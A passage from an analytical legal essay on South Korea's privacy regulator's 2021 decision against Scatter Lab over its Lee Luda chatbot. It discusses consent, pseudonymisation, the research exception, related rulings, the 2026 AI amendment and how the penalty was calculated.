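Most of these points excuse Scatter Lab's actions more than they justify them. The wide use of a phrase doesn't make customers any better informed. Programmers at a conference knew about the 10 billion messages, but someone worried about a boyfriend's slow replies had no reason to know about them. The right to have data deleted helps only people who know that the company is using it, and Cho noted that Scatter Lab's offer did not explain how to request deletion.

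Some companies can reasonably argue that it is hard to ask people for consent again, but this is a poor argument for Scatter Lab because its customers had accounts. The app could have asked active customers the next time they logged in. Choi reported that in January 2021 the company said it planned to add a notice and a confirmation step before its chat analysis services. It could presumably have done the same in February 2020, when it began using the messages for Lee Luda.

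### How the PIPC reasoned

The PIPC rejected the defence in April 2021. Park's case note and Jo's news report give its reasoning in much the same terms:

1. Customers who had simply logged in had not agreed to a new service of this kind, in which other people might see what they had written.
2. The words "new service development" did not allow customers to foresee that their KakaoTalk messages would go into developing and running Lee Luda.
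3. The use therefore restricted their right to control their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.
4. Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them, which breaks the rule of purpose limitation.

Although the policy listed "new service development" as a purpose, the PIPC in effect said that a company can't widen its purpose with a phrase that customers can't understand. That left only the purpose customers did understand, which was getting advice about a relationship.

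Jo reports that the finding covered both training and operating the chatbot. The reasoning fits the operation better, because only the stored replies showed strangers what a customer had written. If Scatter Lab had trained its language model on the messages but filled the response database with sentences by paid writers, there would have been little worry about other people seeing the messages. But customers still couldn't have foreseen that their messages would train a chatbot. It is unclear from the 2021 decision whether that alone would have been a violation, though the Apple case five years later suggests that it would.

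Yoon said companies may not indiscriminately use information collected for one service in others, and must clearly inform people and get their consent. Within weeks, the law firm Shin & Kim gave clients similar advice, warning in a May 2021 note that consent might not be lawful if its scope was so abstract or unclear that people could hardly anticipate the specific use.

### Would a clause about chatbots have been enough?

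Replacing "new service development" with "AI chatbot development" in the clause probably would not have made the consent valid. It would have answered part of the PIPC's objection, since customers who read the clause would have known what kind of product was planned.

Park's test is whether people can foresee concretely *how* a later service will use their information. Most people who read "AI chatbot development" in 2019 would probably have pictured software learning general patterns of speech. They would not have expected it to send their own sentences, unchanged, to hundreds of thousands of strangers. This was Lee Luda's unusual feature, and the new clause would still not have mentioned it.

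The table compares three invented versions of the consent. The last column is a prediction, except in the first row.

| What the app tells the customer | How the customer agrees | Would it be valid? |
|---|---|---|
| "We use your information for new service development." | By logging in | No, as the PIPC decided |
| "We use your information for AI chatbot development." | By logging in | Probably not |
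| "We would like to use your messages in a public chatbot. It may send your sentences to other users word for word. You will get your report even if you refuse." | By ticking a separate box | Probably, for the customer's own ordinary messages |

Scatter Lab would have lost a good deal of data with the third version, because many customers would surely have refused. Those expected refusals are the best evidence that customers had not really agreed to this use under the old clause.

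Even the third version covers only ordinary messages from people old enough to consent for themselves. Couples' chats often contain details of their sex lives, and using those would need separate consent.

Scatter Lab also could not have written any of this in 2016 if it had not yet thought of the chatbot. It would have had to ask people for consent once it planned the chatbot, and leave out the messages of anyone who did not answer. It could not have asked people who had already left the apps, but it should have destroyed their data anyway.

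### The other person in the chat

A better clause would not have obtained consent from the other people in the conversations, because they never saw the login screen. These people probably wrote about half of the sentences.

Scatter Lab had not obtained these partners' consent, as Kim stated. The civic groups, quoted by Cho, included the partners' messages when they described the damage as "a disaster caused by the violation of 10 billion pieces of personal information". Their argument about consent applies even more strongly to the partners, because PIPA gives rights to the person the information is about, regardless of who holds a copy. If logging in was too vague to count as the customer's consent, it can hardly count as the partner's.

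PIPA regulates organisations that process personal information in the course of their activities, not a woman who shows her sister a text. This weakens the argument that a message belongs to both people once it arrives, so the recipient can share it without written permission, as people often do with friends. What the recipient does with the message also matters. Someone who writes to a boyfriend accepts the risk that he will show a friend, but not that a company will keep the message for years and build a product with it.

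A more serious reply is that the rule would have made Science of Love impossible. Suppose Hyunwoo wants to know whether his colleague Dahye likes him. If the app needs Dahye's consent before it can read their chat, he has to tell her that he wants to check her messages for signs of affection, and he then has little reason to use the app instead of asking her directly. Scatter Lab could argue that a reading of the law that abolishes an ordinary and fairly harmless service must be wrong.

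PIPA may have allowed Scatter Lab to use Dahye's messages without her consent. The strict consent rule in Article 39-3 protected users of online services, and Dahye was arguably not a user. If she wasn't, Scatter Lab could have relied on its own justifiable interest under Article 15, provided that interest clearly outweighed her rights. Analysing the chat once, showing Hyunwoo a score and deleting the log might pass this test. Keeping Dahye's messages and putting them in a chatbot almost certainly would not, because she gains nothing from it and carries most of the risk.

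Scatter Lab could also have tried using only the customers' side of each chat. This would have worked for the response database, which consisted of single sentences, but not for training, which needed both sides. It would also have left in some information about other people, since customers wrote about their partners.

The PIPC did not decide between these arguments. Its reasoning on consent was about what the apps' users had agreed to, and none of the violations that Jo lists is a failure to obtain the partner's consent. Its finding about purpose in practice also covered the partners' messages, because it applied to all the KakaoTalk sentences, whoever had written them. So the PIPC decided that Scatter Lab should not have used Dahye's messages for Lee Luda, but left open whether the company could collect them for Hyunwoo's report without asking her.

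In July 2024 the PIPC published a guide to training AI on publicly available personal information. Private conversations between individuals do not count as public under the guide, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 'AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서' 배포* (2024). An AI company therefore can't avoid the question of consent by treating a leaked or uploaded chat as public information.

A similar problem has since appeared in offices. *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야* (최, 2026) reports an analysis by Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, for the Korea Internet & Security Agency. A company might paste a job application into an outside AI service, whose provider then trains its own model on the text. The provider may offer a setting that turns training off, but the applicant has no account and can't use it. Cho argues that such training can count as passing the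 information to a third party, which requires the applicant's informed consent or another legal basis. By that reasoning, an opt-out that only the account holder can use does not protect the other people in the data, such as the applicant or Dahye.

### Apple and the Siri transcripts

On 22 July 2026, the PIPC applied its consent standard to voice recordings, fining Apple Distribution International 252 million won (about $172,000) over recordings of people talking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and transcripts of those recordings. 세계일보's *틱톡에 103억·애플에 2억5천 과징금…행태·음성 정보 무단활용* shows that a second company, Apple Services, received only a corrective order. Its account is more detailed than those of some other reports, which describe the two companies as sharing the fine.

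Until August 2019, Apple used both recordings and transcripts to improve speech recognition and search results without asking users separately. In October 2019 it began asking for consent to use the recordings, but it kept using the transcripts without a valid legal basis. During the investigation, Apple gave users a choice about transcripts too and began filtering personal information out of them.

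Apple's use of the data was much closer to its original purpose than Scatter Lab's. A person who asks Siri for the weather might well expect Apple to use the request to make Siri better at understanding speech, and Apple did not build a product that repeated the requests to strangers. The PIPC still found a violation, which makes it hard to argue that Scatter Lab would have been safe if it had only trained its models on the messages and never displayed them.

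The comparison is limited because Apple's conduct dated from 2019, so the PIPC applied the older law on information networks, whose privacy rules lawmakers later moved into PIPA. That law lacked the Article 15(3) exception, which took effect in August 2020 and covers uses reasonably related to the original purpose. Apple might have had a better defence under the newer rules, at least if it had told users about the transcripts.

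The size of the fine is a poor guide to how seriously the PIPC took the matter. In *몰래 '내 정보' 광고에 쓴 틱톡, 103억 과징금*, an official told 강 (2026) that the regulator used a flat-rate surcharge, capped at 400 million won, because Siri is free. At the same meeting, the PIPC fined TikTok 10.3 billion won because it could base that penalty on advertising revenue.

TikTok had combined consent to personalised advertising with the consent people had to give to use the app. According to 이's *개인정보위, 틱톡·애플에 105억 과징금 부과…'정보주체 동의' 의무 강화*, the PIPC stressed that consent is valid only if people clearly know what they are agreeing to and agree freely. The 2021 decision had focused on whether customers could foresee the use. Science of Love's login would also have failed this later standard, because customers could not refuse the extra use and keep the service.

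### KakaoPay and the credit score

On 11 June 2026, a court took a similarly narrow view of consent in a case involving KakaoPay, a payment company in the Kakao group. Between June 2019 and May 2024, KakaoPay had given the Chinese-owned payment company Alipay the phone numbers, email addresses, registration dates and other information of about 40.45 million users. Alipay used this information to build a score for Apple that estimated whether a customer would be able to pay. The PIPC imposed a penalty of nearly 6 billion won on KakaoPay in January 2025, and KakaoPay sued to overturn it.

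Sung (2026) reported in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* that the Seoul Administrative Court ruled for the PIPC. KakaoPay's users had consented to identification, authentication and billing, but the judges held that this was not specific and clear consent to the transfer or the scoring. They also noted that KakaoPay had sent Alipay information about people who did not use Apple's services.

KakaoPay lost even though its wording was much more definite than Scatter Lab's and a credit check has some connection with billing. If consent to billing does not cover a score that predicts whether someone can pay, consent to relationship advice is very unlikely to cover a companion chatbot. Scatter Lab's position is stronger in one respect, because it built Lee Luda itself, while KakaoPay sent the data to another company abroad.

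The PIPC announced that it had also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. A company that relies on weak consent may therefore have to destroy what it built as well as pay a penalty.

### Training AI on what users type today

Companies now have more room to train AI on their users' words than these cases might suggest. In *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* ("Does AI training with personal information always need consent?"), 방 (2026) published advice from Hwang Hye-jin, a lawyer at the firm DLG, who says it does not. She relies on the PIPC's 2026 guidance on privacy policies for generative AI services. Under this guidance, a company can consider training on users' conversations without new consent if the training is reasonably related to the purpose for which they were collected, as Article 15(3) allows.

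The PIPC gives the example of a company that uses conversations with its own AI service to improve that service's replies. Hwang suggests that such a company should tell users clearly about the training, let them opt out, and automatically remove details such as contact information and account numbers. If it keeps reusing data this way, it must also publish the criteria it applies.

Lee Luda would do badly on each of the four factors that a company has to weigh:

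- Connection with the original purpose: a report on a relationship has little to do with a fictional friend on Facebook.
- Foreseeability: the PIPC found that customers could not have anticipated the use.
- Unfair harm to the person's interests: the bot could show private sentences to strangers.
- Safeguards: Scatter Lab had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses from the training data.

Scatter Lab would have a good argument if it had instead used the chats to make its affection reports more accurate, told customers so, and let them refuse.

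PIPA has a separate exception that allows pseudonymised information to be used for scientific research, whatever purpose it was originally collected for. Scatter Lab relied on this exception in court.

From 9 March 2027, another exception will let companies use personal information for AI development beyond its original purpose, if the PIPC approves. According to Hwang, a company must show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough, that the project has some public or social benefit, and that the risk of unfair harm is very low. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) presents the first two conditions as alternatives, so a company would need to meet only one of them. Hwang's version is probably safer to rely on, because she wrote after the government promulgated the law.

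In February 2021, civic groups asked the National Human Rights Commission to recommend changes to PIPA's rules on consent and pseudonymised information, according to Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They wanted tighter rules, complaining that recent amendments already allowed too much commercial use of data without consent. The PIPC now worries about "consent fatigue", in which people get so many consent requests that they stop reading them, and plans to announce wider reforms by the end of 2026.

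The partner's position will matter more under the new exception, which applies only to information that a company has collected lawfully. To rely on the exception for uploaded chats, a company would have to show that it was entitled to hold Dahye's messages, a question the PIPC left open in 2021.

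## Could the messages be used without consent as research data?

Scatter Lab would not have needed consent if it had properly pseudonymised the messages and used them only for scientific research. It told the Seoul Eastern District Court that it had done both, but the court rejected both claims in June 2025. The PIPC had already made this defence difficult in 2021, when it found that the company had removed no personal details from the training data. For the sentences on GitHub, however, the PIPC applied a rule that covers only pseudonymised information, so it apparently considered them pseudonymised.

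### The three conditions

Under Article 28-2(1), given in English in *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information*, an organisation "may process pseudonymized information without the consent of data subjects" for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. Together with the next paragraph and the definitions in Article 2 of the *Personal Information Protection Act*, this gives three conditions:

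- Pseudonymisation: the organisation must have altered the data so that they "cannot uniquely identify an individual without additional information".
- Purpose: for a company like Scatter Lab, the use must be scientific research, which the Act defines as "research that applies scientific methods".
- Release: anything the organisation passes to a third party must leave out "information that may be used to uniquely identify an individual".

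Suppose a company wants to test whether a model predicts replies better when it knows that two speakers are a couple. It replaces every name and place in a set of chats, trains one model with the relationship labels and another without, and publishes only the two accuracy scores. This use of the chats would very likely meet all three conditions. If the company also publishes the chats, it has to check every line again, because a reader may recognise someone from a detail that the researchers thought harmless.

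The exception could have helped Scatter Lab more than any improvement to its privacy policies. As Hwang points out, it applies even if the research is unrelated to the purpose for which the company collected the data. It also covers customers and other people alike, so Scatter Lab would not have needed consent from partners who had never accepted a policy.

But it took effect too late to cover everything. By then, Scatter Lab had been using the messages for Lee Luda for six months, and the first files had been on GitHub for ten months.

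The table applies the conditions to the three things Scatter Lab did with the messages.

| Use | Pseudonymisation | Purpose | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Failed, on the PIPC's findings | Arguably research | Did not arise inside the company |
| Running the response database | Doubtful, because the filter was incomplete | Very hard to call research | Failed whenever a reply contained identifying details |
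| Publishing on GitHub | Apparently met, in the PIPC's view | Arguably research | Failed, as the PIPC decided |

### Training the model

Scatter Lab's claim to be doing research is most convincing here. The company compared model designs, measured how highly each ranked the right reply and presented its methods to other programmers. The Act counts "technological development" and privately funded research as scientific research, so Scatter Lab could make this claim even though it hoped to make money from the results.

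Scatter Lab's data still contained the personal details that Jo listed. The research exception does not apply to data that hasn't been pseudonymised, however scientific the work, so the PIPC could treat the training as an ordinary breach of purpose limitation.

A good filter would have met only part of the requirement. Hwang lists other duties for pseudonymised information, such as restricting who can access each dataset and checking records of processing and access. Scatter Lab would have had to keep the model's developers from accessing the original chat logs and customer accounts.

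### Running the response database

The live chatbot is much harder to describe as research. Scatter Lab might have learned something from how people talked to Lee Luda, but it ran the bot to entertain users, and the bot would have sent the same replies if nobody at the company had been studying the results. Similarly, a pharmacy that sells a drug after researchers have tested it is usually not doing research itself, even if it keeps sales figures.

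The condition on release causes a separate problem because each reply passed a stored sentence to a user, who was a third party. To rely on the exception, Scatter Lab had to make sure that none of the 100 million sentences contained anything that could be used to identify a person. The company could train a model on pseudonymised chats without showing them to anyone, but this chatbot could reply only by showing users sentences that real people had written.

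The PIPC applied purpose limitation to the database, as it did to the training. Shin & Kim told clients in May 2021 that the PIPC had also objected to these messages being shared without pseudonymisation. Park's case note contains almost the same sentence, but Park was a partner at the firm, so the note does not independently confirm the firm's account. Jo's list of violations does not include this objection.

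### The puzzle of the GitHub finding

The PIPC's finding that Scatter Lab broke Article 28-2(2) by posting the files on GitHub looks contradictory. Pseudonymised information is not supposed to identify anyone by itself, yet the PIPC penalised the company because sentences in the files could help identify people.

The two provisions mostly don't contradict each other, because they set different standards. In the invented message "Jiho, I left your charger at the Seogyo-dong house," a stranger can't tell from the message alone which Jiho is meant, so it may count as pseudonymised. But a neighbour could use the name and the place to identify him, so the company must not release it. If the company replaces both the name and the place, the message meets both standards.

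The PIPC therefore seems to have classed the GitHub sentences as pseudonymised information that was still too revealing to publish, probably because of the imperfect automatic filter that Cho described. It found no comparable treatment of the training data.

Article 28-2(2) applies to information provided "according to paragraph (1)", a phrase missing from the version that the Future of Privacy Forum quotes. Paragraph (1) covers only statistics, scientific research and archiving. On a literal reading, then, the finding implies that Scatter Lab published the files for one of those purposes. This is plausible, since developers often share a model with test samples so that others can try it. But neither Park nor Jo reports any discussion of the purpose, so the finding is weak evidence that the PIPC accepted Scatter Lab's work as research.

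The PIPC could have called the sentences ordinary personal information and penalised the company for passing them on outside the original purpose. Two courts took roughly that approach in the dispute over the map of dog farms. The former legislator argued that partly hiding the names had pseudonymised the list. According to 안, the courts answered that pseudonymised information is still personal information, and that passing it to the animal protection group required the owners' consent. The cases are only loosely comparable because the list dated from 2017, before the research exception existed.

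One can also argue that the GitHub sentences were never pseudonymised. Article 2 describes the missing additional information as information "for restoration to the original state", which suggests something like the company's own table showing that "Person 417" is Minji. If a neighbour can identify Jiho without such a table, the company has arguably not pseudonymised the message about him. The PIPC's classification fits a looser reading, under which the neighbour's own knowledge also counts as additional information.

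The looser reading helps companies because a set of chats could fall under the lighter rules even if a filter missed some given names, as long as the chats stayed inside the company. Relying on this reading would be risky, however, because it is an inference from one finding, and the court later took a stricter view of Scatter Lab's data.

### The court's ruling

In the users' lawsuit, Scatter Lab argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training its AI was scientific research. The Seoul Eastern District Court rejected both claims on 12 June 2025.

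The Korea JoongAng Daily writes that the court found the data not "properly anonymized". "Anonymized" is probably a loose translation. Anonymised data no longer identify anyone even when combined with other information, and the exception does not require that much. Hogan Lovells describes the issue as whether the data were "sufficiently pseudonymized", which matches the company's argument.

Either finding alone would have defeated the defence. The pseudonymisation finding is more secure because it matches what the PIPC found when it investigated the training data. An appeal court could uphold it without addressing research.

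The finding on research matters more to other companies, but its scope is unclear because the published summaries give the conclusion without the reasons. The judges may have meant only that Scatter Lab's project, which ended in a public chatbot, did not qualify, or that developing a commercial product is never scientific research. The newspaper's wording slightly supports the broader reading because it refers to Lee Luda's "development" and not just its operation. The narrower reading fits better with the Act, which expressly includes technological development and privately funded research.

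Kim Borami, a data protection lawyer who commented on the ruling, expected the definition of scientific research to become one of the key standards in AI development.

### Can a commercial product be research?

Several Korean lawyers think developing a new service can qualify as research that doesn't require consent. Two weeks after the PIPC's decision, Shin & Kim advised clients that PIPA permits pseudonymisation for developing new services, and suggested they consider using chats, recordings and images this way. Park took the same view. Hwang wrote in October 2026, more than a year after the court's ruling, that AI development can qualify if it applies scientific methods, and that a company may use the exception to develop new services as well as to improve existing ones.

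These lawyers advise companies that want to use data, so they have reason to favour a broad reading, but the text supports them. The definition is based on the method and does not exclude research that someone hopes to sell. A narrower rule would also be awkward to apply, because if a university and a chatbot company ran the same experiment on the same pseudonymised chats, only the university would be acting lawfully.

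The main objection is that almost any work on software can be called technological development. If developing a new product always counts as research, a technology company can collect messages for one purpose, replace the names and use the messages for whatever it builds next. Purpose limitation would then do little to restrict the companies that hold the most data. Several civic groups challenged the 2020 rules on similar grounds. *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation* (Takagi and Hyun, 2024) reports the groups' argument that the rules violate the constitutional right to control one's own personal information. The exception was still in force in late 2026.

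People also have limited ways to keep their data out of such uses. In October 2020, a mobile phone customer asked the operator not to pseudonymise their data for research, statistics or archiving. The operator refused, and five customers sued. They won in the Seoul High Court in 2023, but the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *2024다210554* (2025) and sent the case back. If a company needs no consent and can refuse requests like this one, the definition of research is one of the few limits left on what it may do with the data.

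A sensible compromise would treat the experiment and the product separately. Scatter Lab's comparison of two ways to rank replies looks like applied research because it tested a technical question and produced a measurable answer, while the daily operation of Lee Luda did neither. Under this approach, the company could have used pseudonymised chats to find out which design worked best, then filled the response database with sentences written by paid writers. A trained model that the company moved straight from the laboratory into a commercial service would be harder to classify, because the Act does not specify when research ends.

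### The difficulty of pseudonymising chats

Even a company that is clearly doing research has to find the identifying details in its chats. Park argues that these are so hard to find in free text that the law should punish a company for missing some only if it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. He adds that companies struggle to judge how much pseudonymisation is enough.

His proposal would protect a careful company from a penalty for missing one nickname. It might have helped Scatter Lab with the GitHub files, where the company had run a filter that missed some identifying details. It would have done little for the training data, because Scatter Lab had removed no such details there and could not easily argue that removing all of them was too hard.

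It is also hard to prove that a filter works. Suppose a company's staff check a random sample of *n* filtered sentences and find no identifying details. If the filter misses details in a proportion *p* of sentences, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

To show that fewer than one sentence in a million is a problem, staff would have to read three million sentences without finding one. At one sentence a second, eight hours a day, this would take one person about 104 days. Even then, a database of 100 million sentences could contain up to 100 problem sentences, and the full 9.4 billion could contain 9,400. Checking also intrudes on privacy, since employees have to read people's intimate messages to make sure that nobody else can recognise them.

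### Guidance since the decision

Scatter Lab had little official guidance on this problem in 2020. According to the law firm Hwawoo (2024), even the PIPC's guidelines of April 2022 covered only structured data, such as tables with a separate column for each type of information. After calls for improvement, the PIPC announced a revision on 2 February 2024 that extended them to unstructured data such as images, speech and video, a category that also includes chat messages.

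Some AI research needs data that could identify a person. According to *PIPC revises pseudonymized information processing guidelines*, published by the professional association IAPP, the PIPC says researchers should compensate for this risk by pseudonymising the other information more heavily, controlling access, restricting software that someone could misuse for identification, and signing a security pledge. These measures suit a closed laboratory but would be of no use for sentences that a chatbot sends to the public.

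The PIPC issued another revision on 31 March 2026. Min (2026), in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, contrasts the Korean approach with practice in the European Union. A European company must first establish a lawful basis for training AI on personal data, such as a legitimate interest, and pseudonymisation helps support that basis. In South Korea, pseudonymisation is itself a condition for using data without consent. A Korean company therefore has more to gain from pseudonymising its data, and more to lose if a court finds the pseudonymisation inadequate, as happened to Scatter Lab.

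The guidance has made the technical standard clearer, but it cannot change the meaning of "research" in the Act. A December 2025 study by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) still reported demand for a clear legal basis for developers to use personal data alongside public data when building AI.

### The 2026 amendment

The National Assembly responded on 20 August 2026 by passing the new exception for AI development, which takes effect in March 2027. It goes further than the research exception because it lets a company with the PIPC's approval use original messages, including names.

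A company must meet all the conditions, despite the wording of the PIPC's English press release. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL) describes the conditions as cumulative in *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), as does 이경태 in *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다* (2026). BKL also lists a requirement for safeguards, such as a secure processing environment, that meet standards set by decree.

Lee Luda would probably not qualify. Scatter Lab could say that removing names and places makes small talk less natural, and that a friendly chatbot has a social benefit for lonely people. But it told the court that its data were already sufficiently pseudonymised, so it would be awkward to claim that pseudonymised data were inadequate. It would also have to persuade the PIPC that sending private sentences to strangers carried a manifestly low risk.

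The exception covers only use for developing or improving AI. BKL notes that giving information to third parties needs separate legal analysis. Approval to train a model would therefore not automatically allow a company to publish the training sentences on GitHub or send them to users as replies.

Critics disagree about whether the law is too loose or too strict. A civic coalition, in *우리 노동의 기록이, 우리를 감시하는 AI가 된다고요?* (2026), objected that almost any AI project could claim a social benefit and that the bill contained no penalties for breaking the conditions. In one of its examples, which resembles the KakaoTalk case, an employer could use colleagues' messages on an office chat system to train AI that later assesses their work. According to BKL, the PIPC must stop the processing if a company fails to meet the conditions. This partly addresses the objection about enforcement, because it would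 prevent further use, but it would not punish the company.

At a seminar on an earlier draft, the law professor Lee So-eun argued that combining strict conditions with advance approval could slow the industry. ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습 데이터 빗장 푼다* (2026) reports that she also found the purposes too broad and the test of "markedly low" risk unclear. That draft accepted technological innovation as a purpose, but BKL does not list it among those in the final law, so a company apparently can't qualify just by building something new.

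Min's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (2026) focuses more on who decides. Under the research exception, a company judges for itself and may have to defend its decision later, as Scatter Lab did. Under the new one, the PIPC approves the project, supervises it and decides whether to stop it. This gives companies more certainty, but the protection of people's messages then depends heavily on how carefully the PIPC examines each application.

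The PIPC opened a proposed enforcement decree to public comment on 23 November 2026, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (박진영, 2026). The decree would require a company to appoint someone responsible for the data and to destroy the data once the company no longer needs it. BKL mentions no change to the definition of scientific research, so a company that pseudonymises its chats and skips the PIPC's approval will still face the question of whether its use counts as scientific research, on which Scatter Lab lost.

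## What did the privacy regulator punish, and how large was the penalty?

On 28 April 2021 the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had violated PIPA in eight ways and ordered it to pay 103.3 million won, about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users whose messages it had taken. Only two of the violations concerned the chatbot. Five were failures in the two advice apps, such as keeping the data of people who had left, and one was the publication on GitHub.

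### The investigation

The PIPC opened its inquiry on 12 January 2021, the day Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum says media reports prompted the inquiry. Choi Seok-jin reported that civic groups soon called for a thorough investigation and punishment.

The PIPC probably found it easier to establish the facts than to decide what PIPA required of an AI developer. Scatter Lab had the messages and privacy policies on file and had already admitted the exposure on GitHub, but the commission had never sanctioned an AI developer for this kind of processing. It therefore asked people from industry, the legal profession, universities and civic groups how AI companies handle personal information and what legal and technical problems this raises. According to Jo, it then discussed the case several times.

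When the result was announced, Chairman Yoon said that even the experts had disagreed. Neither Jo nor the Future of Privacy Forum reports what they disagreed about. It was most likely how specific a consent clause must be and how thoroughly a company must pseudonymise chat text, since lawyers went on debating both questions afterwards. The rules on children and former customers are much clearer.

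The commission decided the case at its seventh plenary meeting, 106 days after opening the inquiry. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), an article comparing AI rules in several countries, gives the decision number as 2021-007-072.

### The eight violations

Jo's list has eight violations if the children's data are counted twice, once for the apps and once for the chatbot. Jo gives an article number only for the GitHub files. The other articles in the table are the ones that fit the conduct in the 2020 text of the *Personal Information Protection Act*. No published breakdown shows how much the PIPC charged for each violation, so the last column lists the financial penalties the Act allowed.

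| Conduct | Service | Article | Penalty available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not informing people clearly when asking for consent | Text At, Science of Love | 22(1) | Fine of up to 10 million won |
| Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent | Text At, Science of Love | 22(6) | Surcharge; fine of up to 50 million won |
| Processing information about sex life without separate consent | Text At, Science of Love | 23(1) | Surcharge |
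| Not destroying the data of members who had left | Text At, Science of Love | 21(1) | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Not destroying or separately storing the data of users inactive for over a year | Text At, Science of Love | 39-6 | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent | Lee Luda | 22(6) | Surcharge; fine of up to 50 million won |
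| Using KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose of collection | Lee Luda | 18(1) | Surcharge |
| Publishing pseudonymised information that could help identify people | GitHub | 28-2(2) | Unclear |

The GitHub finding may have added little or nothing to the total penalty. The Act's surcharge for misusing pseudonymised information applied to processing the data to identify someone, which nobody accused Scatter Lab of doing.

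### Children under 14

Scatter Lab set no minimum age for any of its three services. Yonhap reports that the company collected personal information from 48,000 children under 14 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Lee Luda. The total is 207,000, though a child who used two services may be counted twice.

A clearer privacy policy would not have solved this problem, because a child under 14 who agrees to let a chatbot repeat her messages to strangers still needs a parent's consent. Scatter Lab would have had to ask users their age and contact the parents of those under 14. Few 13-year-olds would want a parent to know they had uploaded a chat to find out whether a classmate likes them, so in practice the rule would keep most children of that age off such an app. After the decision, Scatter Lab said it would restrict its services for under-14s.

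The 39,000 children who used Lee Luda made up about 5% of its 750,000 users. Their position differed from that of children who used the apps because they gave Scatter Lab new information by talking to the bot, whether or not the company held any of their old KakaoTalk messages. Scatter Lab would therefore have needed their guardians' consent even if paid writers had written all the bot's replies.

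### Information about sex life

Jo lists the violation concerning sex life under the two apps, not under Lee Luda. Scatter Lab therefore needed separate consent to produce its relationship reports, regardless of how it later used the messages.

For example, a woman might upload a chat in which she and her boyfriend discuss contraception. The company can't know in advance which chats will contain such messages, so it would have to ask every customer for consent. It could easily do this by adding a box to the upload screen, but the box would cover the woman's consent, not her boyfriend's.

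Health is not on Jo's list, though PIPA protects it in the same way. Couples must have written about illness too, so the finding probably does not cover all the sensitive information in the chats.

### Data that Scatter Lab should have deleted

Scatter Lab broke two rules on keeping personal information. Article 21 required it to destroy information it no longer needed, which would normally include the data of a member who had closed their account. Article 39-6 required it to destroy the data of anyone who had not used its online service for a year, or to store them separately from the data of active users.

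These rules matter particularly for a relationship app because many people need it only once. If a man uploaded a chat in March 2017, learned that his colleague was not interested and never opened the app again, Scatter Lab should have deleted his data or stored it separately in March 2018. But his data could still have been stored with everyone else's in February 2020, when the company began using the messages for Lee Luda.

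Scatter Lab would have had a smaller collection of messages if it had followed the two rules. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody has published the number of former and inactive customers. Their messages may not have been among the 9.4 billion, but excluding them would have been difficult because Scatter Lab had not separated old accounts from current ones.

The 2023 version of the *Personal Information Protection Act* dropped the special rule on inactive users. Companies still have a general duty to destroy data they no longer need, so keeping every old chat indefinitely would be hard to justify.

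### How the PIPC reached 103.3 million won

The total consisted of a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. The two follow different rules.

Article 39-15 limited the surcharge for online services to 3% of the turnover connected with the violation. If the company had no turnover, or the PIPC could not calculate it, the limit was 400 million won. Within these limits, the PIPC had to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and how much the company gained from it.

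Neither the turnover nor the rate that the PIPC used is public. If the PIPC imposed a single surcharge based on turnover, the 3% limit means that the turnover connected with the violation was at least 1.85 billion won (about $1.7 million), since the surcharge was 55.5 million won. At a rate of 2%, the turnover would have been about 2.8 billion won. Most of it would presumably have come from Science of Love, which sold reports, because Lee Luda had been open for only three weeks. If the PIPC instead treated the chatbot as a product without turnover, the surcharge was about 14% of the 400 million won allowed.

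The administrative fines had fixed ceilings. The ceilings in the table add up to 170 million won so, assuming one fine for each violation, the PIPC imposed a little over a quarter of the maximum.

The penalty of 103.3 million won works out to 172 won, or about 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, and to one won for every 91 sentences. The amount per person would be lower if the count included the users' chat partners. None of the money went to the users, though a court later awarded some of them up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells.

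### What Scatter Lab had to correct

The PIPC also ordered corrective measures, but neither Jo nor Park lists them. Under Article 64, it could tell a company to stop a violation, temporarily suspend data processing or take other steps needed to protect the data. To correct the retention failures, Scatter Lab would have had to destroy former members' data and at least store inactive users' data separately.

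*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* describes the decision as "requiring pseudonymization for training a chatbot service". This could refer to one of the orders, but it is more likely a loose summary of the PIPC's reasoning. The PIPC also objected to the lack of valid consent, and a company with valid consent would not have needed the research exception.

The PIPC does not appear to have ordered Scatter Lab to delete all the messages or the trained model. It may have considered an order about the model unnecessary, because the company had promised in January to discard the model and the response database. That promise did not clearly cover the original chat logs. The PIPC went further in the later Alipay case and ordered a credit-scoring model destroyed.

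Money Today's *Song Kyung-hee* (2026), an interview with the PIPC's current chair, reports that people will have a right to have personal data used in AI training deleted, but that the PIPC will not require "machine unlearning" in every case. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, which can be difficult without retraining it. Song would give priority to filtering and further training. For instance, a company might block a person's name from a model's answers without proving that the model retained no trace of it.

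Yonhap reported that Scatter Lab promised on the day of the decision to carry out the corrective measures. It is not publicly known whether the PIPC later checked that it had. The PIPC may gain stronger powers to follow up. In May 2026 it announced plans to impose recurring penalty payments to enforce its investigations and orders, and to reward people who report violations (김, 2026, *중대 개인정보 유출 기업, 매출액 최대 10% 과징금*).

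### The self-checklist for AI companies

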